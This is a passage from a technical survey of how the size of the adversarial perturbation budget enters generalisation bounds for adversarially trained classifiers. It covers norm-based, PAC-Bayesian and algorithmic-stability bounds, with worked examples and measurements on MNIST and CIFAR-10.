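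Yin and colleagues draw two conclusions, one about the penalty and one about the dimension, but their second experiment also contains information about the budget. Suppose a classifier gives one original pixel the weight w. To produce the same score from the four half-strength pixels, their weights must add up to 2w, so their absolute values add up to at least 2|w|. An ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε can then lower the score by at least 2ε|w|, which is what an adversary with budget 2ε could do to the original pixel. If training finds the lowest adversarial loss, it spreads the weight so that the adversary can lower the score by exactly 2ε|w|.

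Adversarial training on the enlarged images with budget ε is therefore equivalent to training on the ordinary ones with budget 2ε, and the two have the same gap. The gap was larger at 3,136 pixels than at 784, so doubling the budget on ordinary MNIST images widened it. This matches the formula, in which quadrupling d has the same effect on ε√d as doubling ε. The smaller images do not allow such an exact comparison, because taking a root of summed squares is not linear.

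A simulation in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) varied the budget. Ten agents jointly trained a logistic-regression classifier, each with ten examples of its own. The examples had 200 coordinates and came from two Gaussian classes with mean +1 and −1 in every coordinate, and one label in ten was wrong. The adversary had a Euclidean budget, so the dual-norm formula again gave the exact worst-case loss. Over 15 trials, the robust generalisation gap increased with ε. The gap was measured in logistic loss, which has no upper limit, so it could keep growing at budgets where a gap in error rates would have to shrink.

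## Neural networks: how the budget enters norm-based bounds

For a linear classifier, the worst attack lowers every score by ε‖w‖*, whatever the input. There is no such formula for neural networks, which alternate weighted sums with a nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), s(z) = max(z, 0). The most harmful perturbation depends on which units are active near the input, and finding it means searching a function that can have many local minima. The first bounds for networks avoided this search by replacing the adversarial loss with a larger one that is easier to analyse. Later bounds use the adversarial loss itself. Most of these contain a term linear in ε, but at common budgets on colour images this term is only a few per cent of the whole bound, which is far above 100 percentage points.

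### A separate attack on each path

Khim and Loh call their replacement the *tree transform*. It lets the adversary choose a different perturbation, of size up to ε, for each path through the network, whereas in a real attack the same perturbed input reaches every unit.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

f(x) = s(x₁ + x₂) + s(x₁ − x₂),

at the input (1, 0) with label +1, where the score is 2. An ℓ∞ adversary can lower x₁ by ε, which lowers both terms. Moving x₂ as well does not help, because it raises one term by at least as much as it lowers the other. The lowest possible score is therefore 2 − 2ε for ε up to 1. Under the tree transform, the adversary can lower x₂ for the first unit and raise it for the second. Each unit then loses 2ε, and the score falls to 2 − 4ε, reaching zero at ε = 0.5.

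Khim and Loh derive the transform by moving the adversary's minimum inside the network one layer at a time. The minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the separate minima, and because s never decreases, the minimum can pass through it. If a unit has a negative output weight, the adversary raises its input instead. At the first layer only linear functions remain, and the worst perturbation shifts each of them by ε times the dual norm of its weights. Each hidden layer multiplies the number of perturbations by its width, so two hidden layers of two units need four perturbations, and three hidden layers of 100 units need a million. Training on the transformed network is therefore practical only for small networks.

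The transformed network is an ordinary network with shifted inputs to its first layer, so the standard proofs for networks without an adversary still work. With k hidden layers, its Rademacher complexity is at most

A · (F·B + D·ε) · (1 + √(2k ln 2)) / √n.

Here B bounds the Euclidean length of the inputs, and F bounds the Frobenius norm of the first weight matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. D is the largest dual norm of any first-layer unit's weight vector. A is the product, over the later layers, of the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit in that layer. In the two-unit network, A and D are both 2, and their product is the 4 in 2 − 4ε. Against an ℓ∞ attack, D is an ℓ1 norm, so it can again introduce a factor of √d.

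### A semidefinite substitute

For networks with one hidden ReLU layer under an ℓ∞ attack, Yin and colleagues use a different replacement, taken from earlier work by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. The gradient of the score depends only on which hidden units are active, so an attack can change the score by at most ε times the largest sum of absolute gradient entries over all on-off patterns. In the two-unit network this largest sum is 2, so the limit is 2ε, which the real adversary achieves exactly. Networks with many hidden units have too many patterns to check. Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation that computers can solve efficiently, gives an upper limit on the largest sum by also allowing solutions that do not correspond to any pattern.

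This limit depends on the weights but not on the input. The substitute loss therefore subtracts the same amount from every example's margin, as in the linear case. The attack adds at most

2ε b₁b₂ / (ρ√n)

to the complexity, and twice that to the gap bound. (The printed theorem leaves out the factor of two.) Here ρ is the margin, b₁ limits the sum of all absolute first-layer weights, and b₂ limits the sum of the Euclidean norms of the classes' output weights.

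This term does not include the dimension, but b₁ can be very large. Suppose a network for MNIST has 100 hidden units, each with 784 equal weights and Euclidean norm 1, and ten output vectors of norm 1. Then b₁ is 2,800 and b₂ is 10. With a margin of 10, 60,000 images and ε = 0.1, the attack alone adds about 460 percentage points to the gap bound. Yin and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, and the robust generalisation gap, measured with PGD, fell as the penalty rose. This agrees with the theorem, although the experiment did not compare other penalties.

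### A lower bound inherited from linear classifiers

For networks of any depth, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the complexity of the true worst-case scores. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. If r limits the product of the layers' spectral norms, the complexity under an ℓ∞ attack is at least

c · r · ( ‖X‖_F/n + ε√(d/n) )

for some universal constant c. The matrix X contains all n training inputs, so ‖X‖_F/n equals their root-mean-square length divided by √n.

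The proof uses a ReLU network to represent a linear classifier. Since z = s(z) − s(−z), two hidden units with weights w and −w, followed by output weights 1 and −1, compute ⟨w, x⟩ exactly. The spectral norms of the two layers are √2‖w‖₂ and √2, with product 2‖w‖₂. Extra layers can pass the two hidden values on unchanged, because neither is negative. The class therefore contains every linear classifier with ‖w‖₂ up to r/2, so its complexity is at least that of these classifiers. The term in ε, with its factor √d, then follows from the linear theorem.

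Any bound derived from the complexity of this class must include a term linear in ε, although a trained network's generalisation gap may be much smaller.

### What a bound on a substitute leaves out

Awasthi and colleagues object that a bound on a substitute loss may not give a meaningful bound on the original adversarial loss. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude that such results cannot bound the robust generalisation gap.

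The difficulty is in the training term. Write R̂(Tf) for the average training loss of the transformed network. The tree-transform theorem bounds R_ε(f) by R̂(Tf) plus terms that shrink with n. Subtracting the true adversarial training risk from both sides gives

R_ε(f) − R̂_ε(f) ≤ [ R̂(Tf) − R̂_ε(f) ] + terms that shrink with n.

More data does not shrink the bracket, because the bracket compares two losses on the same examples. The table shows its size for the two-unit network with the ramp loss and a margin of 1, if every training example behaves like the input (1, 0).

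| Budget ε | True worst score | True loss | Tree-transform score | Tree-transform loss | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At ε = 0.5 the substitute loss is at its maximum on examples that the real adversary cannot harm. The linear term in Khim and Loh's complexity bound therefore does not describe how the whole gap bound depends on ε. The theorem is still a valid upper bound on adversarial risk, and it is useful when a learner makes R̂(Tf) small by training on the substitute loss.

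### Bounds on the adversarial loss itself

Awasthi and colleagues bounded the complexity of the true worst-case scores for networks with one hidden layer. Let m be the number of hidden units, W a limit on the ℓ_p norm of each unit's weights, and Λ a limit on the sum of absolute output weights. From here on, B is the largest input norm, measured in the attack's own ℓ_r norm. For ReLU units, the complexity is at most

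WΛ · max(1, d^(1−1/r−1/p)) · (B + ε)/√n · (1 + √(3.6 d(m + 1))).

The budget now appears only in the sum B + ε, which is the largest norm an attacked input can have. The last factor comes from bounding the real loss. It is about 530 for 784 pixels and 100 hidden units, and Awasthi and colleagues call its dependence on d and m unfortunate.

They also give a bound that replaces this factor with two counts. Under its worst perturbation, each training input switches some hidden units on and others off. The first count is the largest number of different on-off patterns that the training set can produce in a single network. The second is the number of ways inputs can be grouped by pattern as the weights vary. They argue that, under certain assumptions, the number of patterns is at most m raised to a power of order 1/ε². This limit falls as the budget grows, but the argument does not cover the number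 of groupings, which also multiplies the bound.

For deeper networks, the obstacle is that the worst perturbation of an input differs from one network to another. Standard proofs fix the training inputs and work through the layers one at a time. Under attack, the worst-case input depends on the weights of all the layers, including those the proof has not yet reached.

Xiao and colleagues get round this with covering numbers. A *cover* is a finite list of networks such that every network in the class has nearly the same losses on the training set as some network on the list. A shorter list means a lower complexity. To build one, they need to know how far the adversarial losses of two networks f and g can differ on an example. Suppose f has the larger adversarial loss, and let x̄ be the worst input for f. The adversarial loss of g is at least its loss at x̄, so

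(adversarial loss of f) − (adversarial loss of g) ≤ (loss of f at x̄) − (loss of g at x̄).

Both networks on the right have the same input, x̄. The argument uses only the bound B + ε on the norm of x̄, so no formula for x̄ is required. If the weights of f and g are close in every layer, their outputs at x̄ are also close, so a cover of the weight matrices gives a cover of the adversarial losses.

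For a ReLU network with l layers and N weights in total, where M_j limits the Frobenius norm of layer j, the complexity of the adversarial ramp losses is at most

(24/(ρ√n)) · max(1, d^(1/2−1/r)) · (B + ε) · √(N ln 3l) · M₁M₂⋯M_l.

Covering the weights directly brings in the factor √N. Xiao and colleagues also proved that, for a suitable activation function and dataset, the complexity of the worst-case scores is at least of order (B + ε)M₁⋯M_l/√n. A better proof might therefore remove the dependence on depth and width, but not the factor B + ε.

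### Noise in the weights

PAC-Bayesian bounds contain the same factor but are derived differently. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a distribution P over weights, usually a Gaussian centred at zero. After training, it defines a second distribution Q, a Gaussian centred at the learned weights. If random weights from Q give nearly the same scores as the learned ones, the gap is at most of order √(KL/n), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P.

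With noise of standard deviation σ in every weight, the KL divergence is ‖w‖₂²/(2σ²), so more noise tightens the bound. But the noise must not change the scores by more than a fraction of the margin, and its effect on the scores is proportional to the input norm. An attack raises the largest input norm from B to B + ε, so σ must be multiplied by B/(B + ε). The KL divergence then grows as (B + ε)², and its square root grows as B + ε.

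Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro derived a bound of this kind for ordinary networks without an adversary. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) and Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) extended the approach to attacks. Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, treat networks that classify whole graphs. Their adversary may move the feature vector of every node by up to ε and also rewire the graph in any way. For l layers, K classes and n training graphs, the gap bound is of order

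√( ( l²K(B + ε)²S²‖w‖₂² + ln(nl/δ) ) / (ρ²n) ),

where S depends on the layers' spectral norms. (The formula is slightly different in one special case.) Rewiring adds nothing to this expression, because the matrix that passes information between nodes has spectral norm at most 1 for every graph. The cost of rewiring appears only in the training term, which counts the training graphs that the attack pushes below the margin.

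An earlier bound for graph convolutional networks also contains (B + ε)², but has h log(lh) in place of K, where h is the largest layer width. The improvement to K is less well established than the dependence on ε, because Liang and colleagues treat the change in the network's output as linear in the weight noise, which is correct only to first order. For a network w₂w₁x, weight noise u₁ and u₂ also produces the term u₁u₂x, which the linear formula omits.

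### What B + ε adds when ε is small

Replacing B with B + ε multiplies a bound by 1 + ε/B, so the increase depends on which measure of input size the bound uses. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the effect of ε in the lower bound of Yin and colleagues depends on the size of ε√d relative to the root-mean-square length of the images, which is about 30 for CIFAR-10 and 9.4 for MNIST. The upper bound of Xiao and colleagues contains √d(B + ε) with B = 1, the largest pixel value, so ε√d is added to √d instead.

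| Data and budget | ε√d | Increase in the lower bound | Increase in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.7 | 6% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 3.5 | 12% | 6% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.8 | 30% | 10% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.4 | 89% | 30% |

If the weight norms and the margin stay fixed, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 raises the upper bound by only 3%. The bound is linear in ε, but it changes little over the usual range of budgets on colour images. In practice, the weight norms and the margin change with the training radius, and this can affect the bound far more than the explicit ε does.

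### Weight norms in standard and adversarial training

Xiao and colleagues measured this indirect effect at one radius, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using PGD for adversarial training. They trained 88 networks with several versions of the VGG image-classification architecture on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For each network, they divided the product of the layers' Frobenius norms by the fifth-percentile training margin, which they measured on attacked images for the adversarially trained networks. This ratio was consistently larger after adversarial training. They suggest that networks with small weights cannot fit the attacked training images, but they have not tested this explanation at scale.

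For one architecture, VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, they also compared the gaps.

| Training | Natural generalisation gap | Robust generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.45 points | 0 |
| Adversarial | 26.34 points | 58.90 points |

The standard network's gap is zero because the attack defeats it on every training and test image. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise from 10.45 to 26.34 points to larger weight norms. Their measurements fit this explanation, but adversarial training also changes much else about a network. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, reduced the norms and improved generalisation but made the networks fit the training data less well.

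Xiao and colleagues attribute the further rise from 26.34 to 58.90 points partly to ε, but their argument, which compares their bound with an older natural one, is weak. Their bound is larger by a factor of about h√(ln l) · (B + ε)/B. With a width of 512 and 19 layers, h√(ln l) is about 880, but it comes from the method of proof and would remain at ε = 0. The factor that depends on the budget, (B + ε)/B, is 1.03, and a 3% increase cannot explain a gap that more than doubles in the same network. The margin might explain more of the rise, since the attack lowers the margins on the training images, but Xiao and colleagues use the same ratio of norms to margin for both gaps.

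With only one training radius, the experiment also cannot show how weight norms change as ε grows.

### Bounds far above 100 percentage points

Xiao and colleagues report that their bounds for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 exceed 10⁹, although a gap in error rates cannot exceed 1. The gap bound is also far above 1 for a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units and one output. With the 60,000 MNIST images, and assuming that the product of the weight norms equals the margin, it is about 2,400 without an attack and 3,100 at ε = 0.3. Reducing it below 1 would require about 350 billion images without an attack and 590 billion at ε = 0.3.

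A bound that exceeds 1 at every budget gives no information about the size of the gap, because every gap between 0 and 1 satisfies it. For the same reason, it does not show that the gap grows with ε. Comparing two bounds that both exceed 1 also does not show which of two networks has the larger gap.

The form of the bound still has some use. With a matching lower bound, it shows how the complexity of the class depends on ε, and therefore what any proof of this type must include. It can also suggest experiments, such as penalising a particular norm and measuring the gap, but the evidence then comes from the experiment. Bounds that follow the training algorithm need not cover every network with the same weight norms.

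### A guaranteed gap that shrinks with the budget

A lower bound on the generalisation gap would be informative even when the upper bounds are not. More and colleagues connect their lower bound, described earlier for squared error and noisy labels, to the *law of robustness*, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021. The law concerns a model's Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. If a model with p parameters fits noisy labels for n inputs in d dimensions, L must be at least of order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. This holds for a broad family of input distributions, with inputs of length about 1.

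The lower bound of More and colleagues is

σ² − (√R̂_0 + Lε)²,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. It subtracts the largest training loss possible under attack from σ², the smallest possible risk.

For fixed L and R̂_0, the guaranteed gap falls to zero at ε = (σ − √R̂_0)/L. By the law of robustness, this budget is at most of order (σ − √R̂_0)√(p/(nd)). Larger models can have smaller Lipschitz constants, so the guarantee can extend to larger budgets.

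The gap need not shrink when the guarantee does. The proof uses σ² as the minimum risk at every budget, which ignores any harm the attack does to new inputs, and it assumes that the attack does the greatest possible harm to every training input. With an overfitted model, the attack can do little harm to training inputs and much more to new ones.

Suppose that the true mean of the label is a linear function with slope ½, and each label is 0.5 above or below it. A model equals the true mean except near the training points. At each training point, the model is 0.3 closer to the observed label than the true mean is, and it is flat within a Euclidean distance of 0.3. Such a model can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 if the training points are at least 2.4 apart. For ε up to 0.3, an attack leaves the training loss at 0.2² = 0.04, but the adversarial loss is (0.5 + ε/2)² on new inputs that are at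 least 1.5 from every training point.

| Budget ε | Guaranteed minimum gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.38 |

The guarantee is exact without an attack. By ε = 0.3 it has fallen to zero, while the gap has almost doubled.

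## Stability: how the budget and training time act together

Unlike norm-based bounds, stability bounds depend on the training algorithm, specifically on how much the trained model changes when one training example changes. For adversarial training by gradient descent, the best-known stability bound contains the product of ε and the training time, and this term does not shrink as the training set grows. The product is partly a result of the method of proof, since for convex losses and exact attacks the bound can use the square root of the training time instead.

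### Replacing one training example

A training algorithm A turns a training set S into a model A(S), possibly with some randomness. Write h(w, z) for the adversarial loss of the weights w on a labelled example z. The algorithm is *uniformly stable* with constant s if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and for any z,

E[ h(A(S), z) − h(A(S′), z) ] ≤ s,

where the expectation is over the algorithm's own randomness.

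The expected robust generalisation gap of such an algorithm is at most s. The proof replaces the i-th training example with a newly drawn example z′. The model trained before the swap was not trained on z′, so its expected loss on z′ is the adversarial risk. The model trained after the swap was trained on z′, so its expected loss on z′ equals a model's expected loss on one of its own training examples. The expected gap is the difference between these two losses, averaged over i, and stability limits each difference to s.

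### A gradient that jumps

At each step t, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one training example and moves the weights against the gradient of its loss, multiplied by a step size α_t. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved in 2016 that SGD is stable when the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually with the weights. The adversarial loss is not smooth, because a small change in the weights can switch the worst perturbation from one side of the perturbation ball to the other, so the gradient can jump.

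For a one-dimensional logistic classifier with weight w, a positive example at x = 1 and a budget of 0.1, the adversary moves x to 0.9 if w is positive and to 1.1 if w is negative. The slope of the loss therefore jumps from −0.55 to −0.45 at w = 0, whereas without an adversary it is −0.5 on both sides.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, limit the size of this jump. They make three assumptions about the ordinary loss g, with all gradients taken with respect to the weights:

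- The loss changes by at most L times the change in the weights.
- Its gradient changes by at most β times the change in the weights.
- Its gradient changes by at most L_z times the change in the input.

The worst inputs for two weight vectors w₁ and w₂ both lie within ε of the original input, so they are at most 2ε apart. Hence

‖∇h(w₁) − ∇h(w₂)‖ ≤ β‖w₁ − w₂‖ + 2L_zε.

Xiao and colleagues call this property *approximate smoothness*. The first term goes to zero as the two weight vectors approach each other, but the second does not. In the example, L_z is ½ near w = 0, so the inequality bounds the jump by 0.1, which is its actual size.

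### The distance between two runs

Suppose two SGD runs start from the same weights and make the same random choices, but their training sets differ in one of n examples. Let δ_t be the distance between their weights after t steps. With probability 1/n, the next step uses the example that differs. Each gradient has length at most L, so this step adds at most 2α_tL to the distance.

Otherwise both runs use the same example. Assume that g is convex in the weights, as it is for a linear classifier with logistic loss, and that α_t is at most 1/β. If the adversary gave both runs the same perturbed input, a gradient step could not move them apart. But the perturbed inputs can be 2ε apart, so the step can add up to 2α_tL_zε. On average,

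E[δ_{t+1}] ≤ E[δ_t] + α_t(2L_zε + 2L/n).

Summing over the steps and multiplying by L, to convert distance into loss, gives the theorem of Xiao and colleagues:

expected gap ≤ (2L·L_z·ε + 2L²/n) · Σα_t.

At ε = 0 this is the result of Hardt, Recht and Singer. The second term comes from the example that differs and falls as 1/n. The first comes from examples that both runs share, so it does not contain n. The two terms are equal at

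n = L/(L_zε),

and the budget term is the larger one for any bigger training set. If L and L_z are equal, this happens at 100 examples for ε = 0.01 and at 10 for ε = 0.1.

If the loss also has curvature of at least μ in every direction, each step shrinks the distance between the runs by a factor of 1 − α_tμ. The gap bound then levels off at (2L·L_z·ε + 2L²/n)/μ as training continues.

Training usually runs for a set number of passes through the data, so the number of steps, T, is proportional to n. With a constant step size, the second term then stays the same as n grows, but the first grows in proportion to n because it contains no n to offset the growth in T. Taken literally, the bound allows more data to widen the gap. For linear classifiers with weights of limited size, the Rademacher bounds rule this out, because they shrink as 1/√n at every budget.

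The recursion is also too pessimistic for short runs. It adds 2α_tL_zε at every shared step, even though the two runs are identical until they first sample the example that differs. The chance that they sample it within T steps is at most T/n, so for a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most T/n at every ε.

### Growth with T or with its square root

Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, had earlier applied a general result on non-smooth convex losses. With a constant step size α, it limits the distance between the runs to the order of

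Lα√T + LαT/n.

This bound does not contain ε, so it does not approach the smooth result as the budget goes to zero. Farnia and Ozdaglar avoided the non-smooth term by assuming that the loss is strongly concave in the input, which is rarely true for neural networks. Under this assumption, the worst perturbation changes gradually with the weights, and the distance is of order LαT/n.

Xiao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the distance, of order

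L_zεα√T + LαT/n.

The construction uses a convex loss for which the one example that differs between the training sets moves one run across a kink in the loss, while the other run stays where it started. Every later step moves the first run in a new direction, at right angles to all its previous steps. After T such steps of equal length, the distance between the runs is √T times the length of one step.

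The paper's upper and lower bounds do not establish its conclusion that robust test accuracy falls at a rate between ε√T and εT when T is large. The lower bound concerns the distance between weights for one artificial loss, and models with very different weights can have the same generalisation gap.

For exact attacks, the upper bound can be reduced to the same √T rate with an inequality that Xiao and colleagues prove but do not use in this way. The adversarial loss is itself convex, since a maximum of convex functions is convex. Write η for 2L_zε, and let q be the length of the difference between the two runs' gradients on a shared example. If q exceeds η, the inner product of this difference with the difference in weights is at least (q − η)²/β. A large difference in gradients therefore also pulls the runs together. With α at most 1/β, expanding the squared distance after one step gives

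δ_{t+1}² ≤ δ_t² − 2α²(q − η)² + α²q² ≤ δ_t² + 2α²η².

The largest increase occurs at q = 2η, and the increase is smaller still when q is below η. Since each shared step adds at most a fixed amount to the *squared* distance, the distance grows only as √T, and

expected gap ≤ 2√2 · L·L_z·ε·α√T + 2L²αT/n.

The table compares the three upper bounds on the expected gap in loss for L = L_z = 1, α = 0.001, 1,000 training examples and 10,000 steps. The middle column uses a constant of 2 because two gradients differ by at most 2L.

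| Budget ε | Bound growing with εT | Bound without ε | Bound growing with ε√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.023 |
| 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.22 | 0.048 |

Inexact attacks can produce the faster growth. Suppose the loss is −wx with x = 0, and a faulty attack moves x by ε in the direction of the sign of w, which lowers the loss instead of raising it. At every step, a run with positive w then moves up by αε and one with negative w moves down by αε, so the distance between them grows in proportion to εT. The correct attack moves x the other way, which moves both runs back towards zero. Both Xing and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues add a term for attack error to their bounds and recommend accurate attacks during training.

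### Early stopping, step sizes and weight averaging

A short run has a small gap but may leave the training loss high. To balance the two, Xiao and colleagues add a standard bound on the optimisation error, which gives a limit on excess adversarial risk:

2L·L_z·ε·αT + 2L²αT/n + D²/(αT) + L²α.

Here D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. The sum is smallest at

T* = D / ( α√(2L·L_z·ε + 2L²/n) ).

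Where the budget term dominates, quadrupling ε halves the best training time, T*. With D = 1 and the other values as in the table, T* falls from 22,400 steps at ε = 0 to 6,700 at 0.01 and 3,500 at 0.04. But if the √T bound replaces the first term, T* is 22,400, 21,800 and 20,400 steps at the same budgets. For convex losses and exact attacks, there is therefore little theoretical reason to stop much earlier at a larger budget. Early stopping does help image networks, whose robust test accuracy can fall late in training, but their losses are not convex.

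The bound of Xiao and colleagues depends on the step-size schedule only through the sum of the steps. A cyclic schedule that rises linearly from 0 to 2α and falls back to 0 has the same sum as a constant step size of α over the same number of steps. The cyclic schedule therefore improves the bound only if training needs fewer steps, which Xiao and colleagues report is usually the case.

Weight averaging uses the average of all the weight vectors along a run instead of the last one. The distance between the averages of two runs is at most the average distance between the runs. If the bound on that distance grows linearly during training, its average is half its final value, so averaging halves the bound on the generalisation gap, including its budget term. The gap itself may not halve. The bound on the optimisation error stays the same.

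### Training methods without the budget term

Xing and colleagues try to keep training away from the kinks. In linear regression with a Euclidean adversary, for example, the worst-case squared error is

( |⟨w, x⟩ − y| + ε‖w‖₂ )².

The adversarial loss has a kink where the prediction is exactly right, because the adversary can then increase the error equally well in either direction. Training that fits the data closely moves towards such points. The loss also has a kink at w = 0. Xing and colleagues add a little Gaussian noise to the weights and the input before computing each attack, so that a step is unlikely to land near a kink. They prove that this improves stability for linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, under assumptions that include Gaussian inputs.

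Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) change the training algorithm and leave the kinks in the loss, in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*. Their algorithm keeps a second, slowly moving copy u of the weights w and adds a penalty (p/2)‖w − u‖² to the adversarial training loss. If the original loss is convex, the penalised loss has curvature of at least p, so replacing one example moves its minimiser by at most 2L/(np), even if the loss has kinks. The algorithm approximates this minimiser, moves u part of the way towards it, and repeats.

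If the approximation is accurate enough, the bound on the gap is of order L²Σα_t/n, with no separate term in ε. The budget term in the earlier theorem therefore comes from SGD and its analysis, and does not always accompany an adversarial loss. As p goes to zero, the method becomes weight averaging. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues have no comparable guarantee for weight averaging, but it works about as well in practice. On CIFAR-10, their method raised robust accuracy by 0.9 or 3.3 percentage points, depending on the training loss. Additional training images raised it by about 7.5 points with either loss.

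### What changes for deep networks

Deep networks violate the assumptions of the convex theorem. Their losses are not convex in the weights, and with ReLU units even the ordinary loss has a gradient that jumps when a unit switches on or off. The constant L_z must also hold for every weight vector that training might visit, which requires a limit on the size of the weights even for logistic regression.

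Without convexity, a shared step can stretch the distance between two runs by a factor of 1 + α_tβ, and these factors multiply. Xiao and colleagues control them with step sizes that shrink as 1/(βt). For large n, their main non-convex bound is then about 2L·L_z·ε·T/β. A sharper version in their appendix, for losses between 0 and B, is about

2√( 2B·L·L_z·ε·T / (βn) )

when the budget term dominates. It grows with the square root of ε and of T/n, the number of passes through the data, so more data no longer loosens the bound at a fixed number of passes. With all the constants equal to 1, ε = 0.01, 1,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the main bound is about 220 and the full version of the sharper one 0.94. For a loss that cannot exceed 1, even the sharper bound says very little.

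In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Arora allow a constant step size for networks with one wide hidden layer and smooth units. If the attacks are exact, the distance between runs is again of order α√T + αT/n, for perturbations of any size. The network must be wide enough for its loss to be nearly convex along the run, and the required width grows as (αT)². With inputs of length up to 10 and a smoothness constant of 1 for the units, αT = 10 requires about a million hidden units. This condition limits the training time at a given width, and Zhang and colleagues interpret the limit as a form of early stopping.

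Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, object that approximate smoothness does not distinguish one attack from another. Any rule that moves inputs by at most ε satisfies the same inequality, with the same 2L_zε term. This includes a rule that shifts each input by a fixed amount regardless of the weights, even though training with that rule is ordinary training on different data.

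Tian and Mao define the *expansiveness* of an attack as the distance the perturbed input moves when the weights change, divided by the size of the change in the weights. If this ratio is bounded, their bound on the generalisation gap falls to zero as 1/n. Standard PGD uses the sign of each gradient coordinate, which can flip after a tiny change in the weights, so its expansiveness is not bounded. For the loss under this attack, their bound approaches a constant that can be as large as 2ε√d times the loss's sensitivity to its input.

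Despite the 1/n rate, the bound on the distance between runs grows exponentially with the number of training steps T when the loss is non-convex. It contains a sum of powers, up to the power T, of a number that is at least 2. After 20 steps this sum is over two million, so the bound is uninformative for any realistic training run.

Their experiments are more informative. They replaced the sign function in PGD with a smooth approximation and trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The gap shrank as the function became smoother, so ε alone does not determine it. But the networks trained with a very smooth function remained vulnerable to standard PGD even on the training images. The bounds in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) suggest that updating perturbations and weights simultaneously may lead to a smaller gap than fully optimising the perturbations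 at every step.

Other recent papers extend stability analysis to new settings. *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for networks on graphs whose nodes and connections are both attacked. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random perturbations, includes an analysis of adversarial training based on approximate smoothness.

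### The data and the starting point

Uniform stability considers the worst possible pair of training sets. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, average over training sets drawn from the actual distribution instead. For convex losses, a constant step size and a single pass through the data, their gap bound is

2L·L_z·ε·αT + (2LαT/n) · ( (1 + √2)σ + 2√(2L·L_z·ε) ) + 4L√(αrT)/n.

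Here σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the gradient across examples, and r is the excess adversarial risk of the initial weights. Initial weights with low excess risk, or a distribution whose examples have similar gradients, therefore reduce the bound, but only in the terms that shrink with n. The first term is the same as in the theorem of Xiao and colleagues.

For non-convex losses, Wang and colleagues also assume that the curvature of the ordinary loss changes gradually with the weights and the input. The resulting bound is smaller when the adversarial loss has low curvature at the starting point, and it depends on ε through both the gradient and the curvature.

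*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* extends the convex theorem to K connected agents with N examples each. After every gradient step, each agent averages its weights with those of its neighbours. Averaging cannot increase the largest distance between corresponding agents in two runs, so a similar recursion applies and gives

expected gap ≤ 2L( L_zε + L/(KN) ) · Σα_t.

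More agents reduce only the second term. In the logistic-regression simulation described earlier, the gap also rose with the number of steps. The gap was smaller when all ten agents were connected than when they worked alone. The bound does not capture this effect because it does not depend on how the agents are connected.

The simulation agrees with the direction of the theorem but is weak evidence for the mechanism behind it. With a linear classifier and a Euclidean adversary, the worst-case logistic loss has a kink only at w = 0, so jumps in the gradient can hardly explain the rise with ε once the weights have moved away from zero. The simulation also used a step size of 0.03, which is outside the range the theorem covers. The inputs have a squared length of about 400, so β is about 100 and the largest permitted step size is about 0.01.

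## The gap measured in trained networks

The upper bounds for deep networks are far too loose to predict the size of the gap, so it has to be measured. Schmidt and colleagues' 2018 CIFAR-10 network was a wide residual network, a deep image classifier with shortcuts between its layers. It correctly labelled about 87% of clean test images (the paper misprints this as an error rate) but only 47% of attacked ones. It classified almost all the attacked training images correctly, so its robust generalisation gap was about 53 points. At most 13 of these points can come from errors on clean images. The other 40 or more come from boundary risk, because the attack could push many more test images than training images across the decision boundary.

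On MNIST, the same training method reached about 90% accuracy on attacked test images, with test error close to training error, even though the budgets common on MNIST are several times as large as those on CIFAR-10. The gap therefore depends on the data as well as the size of ε.

### Training on fewer images

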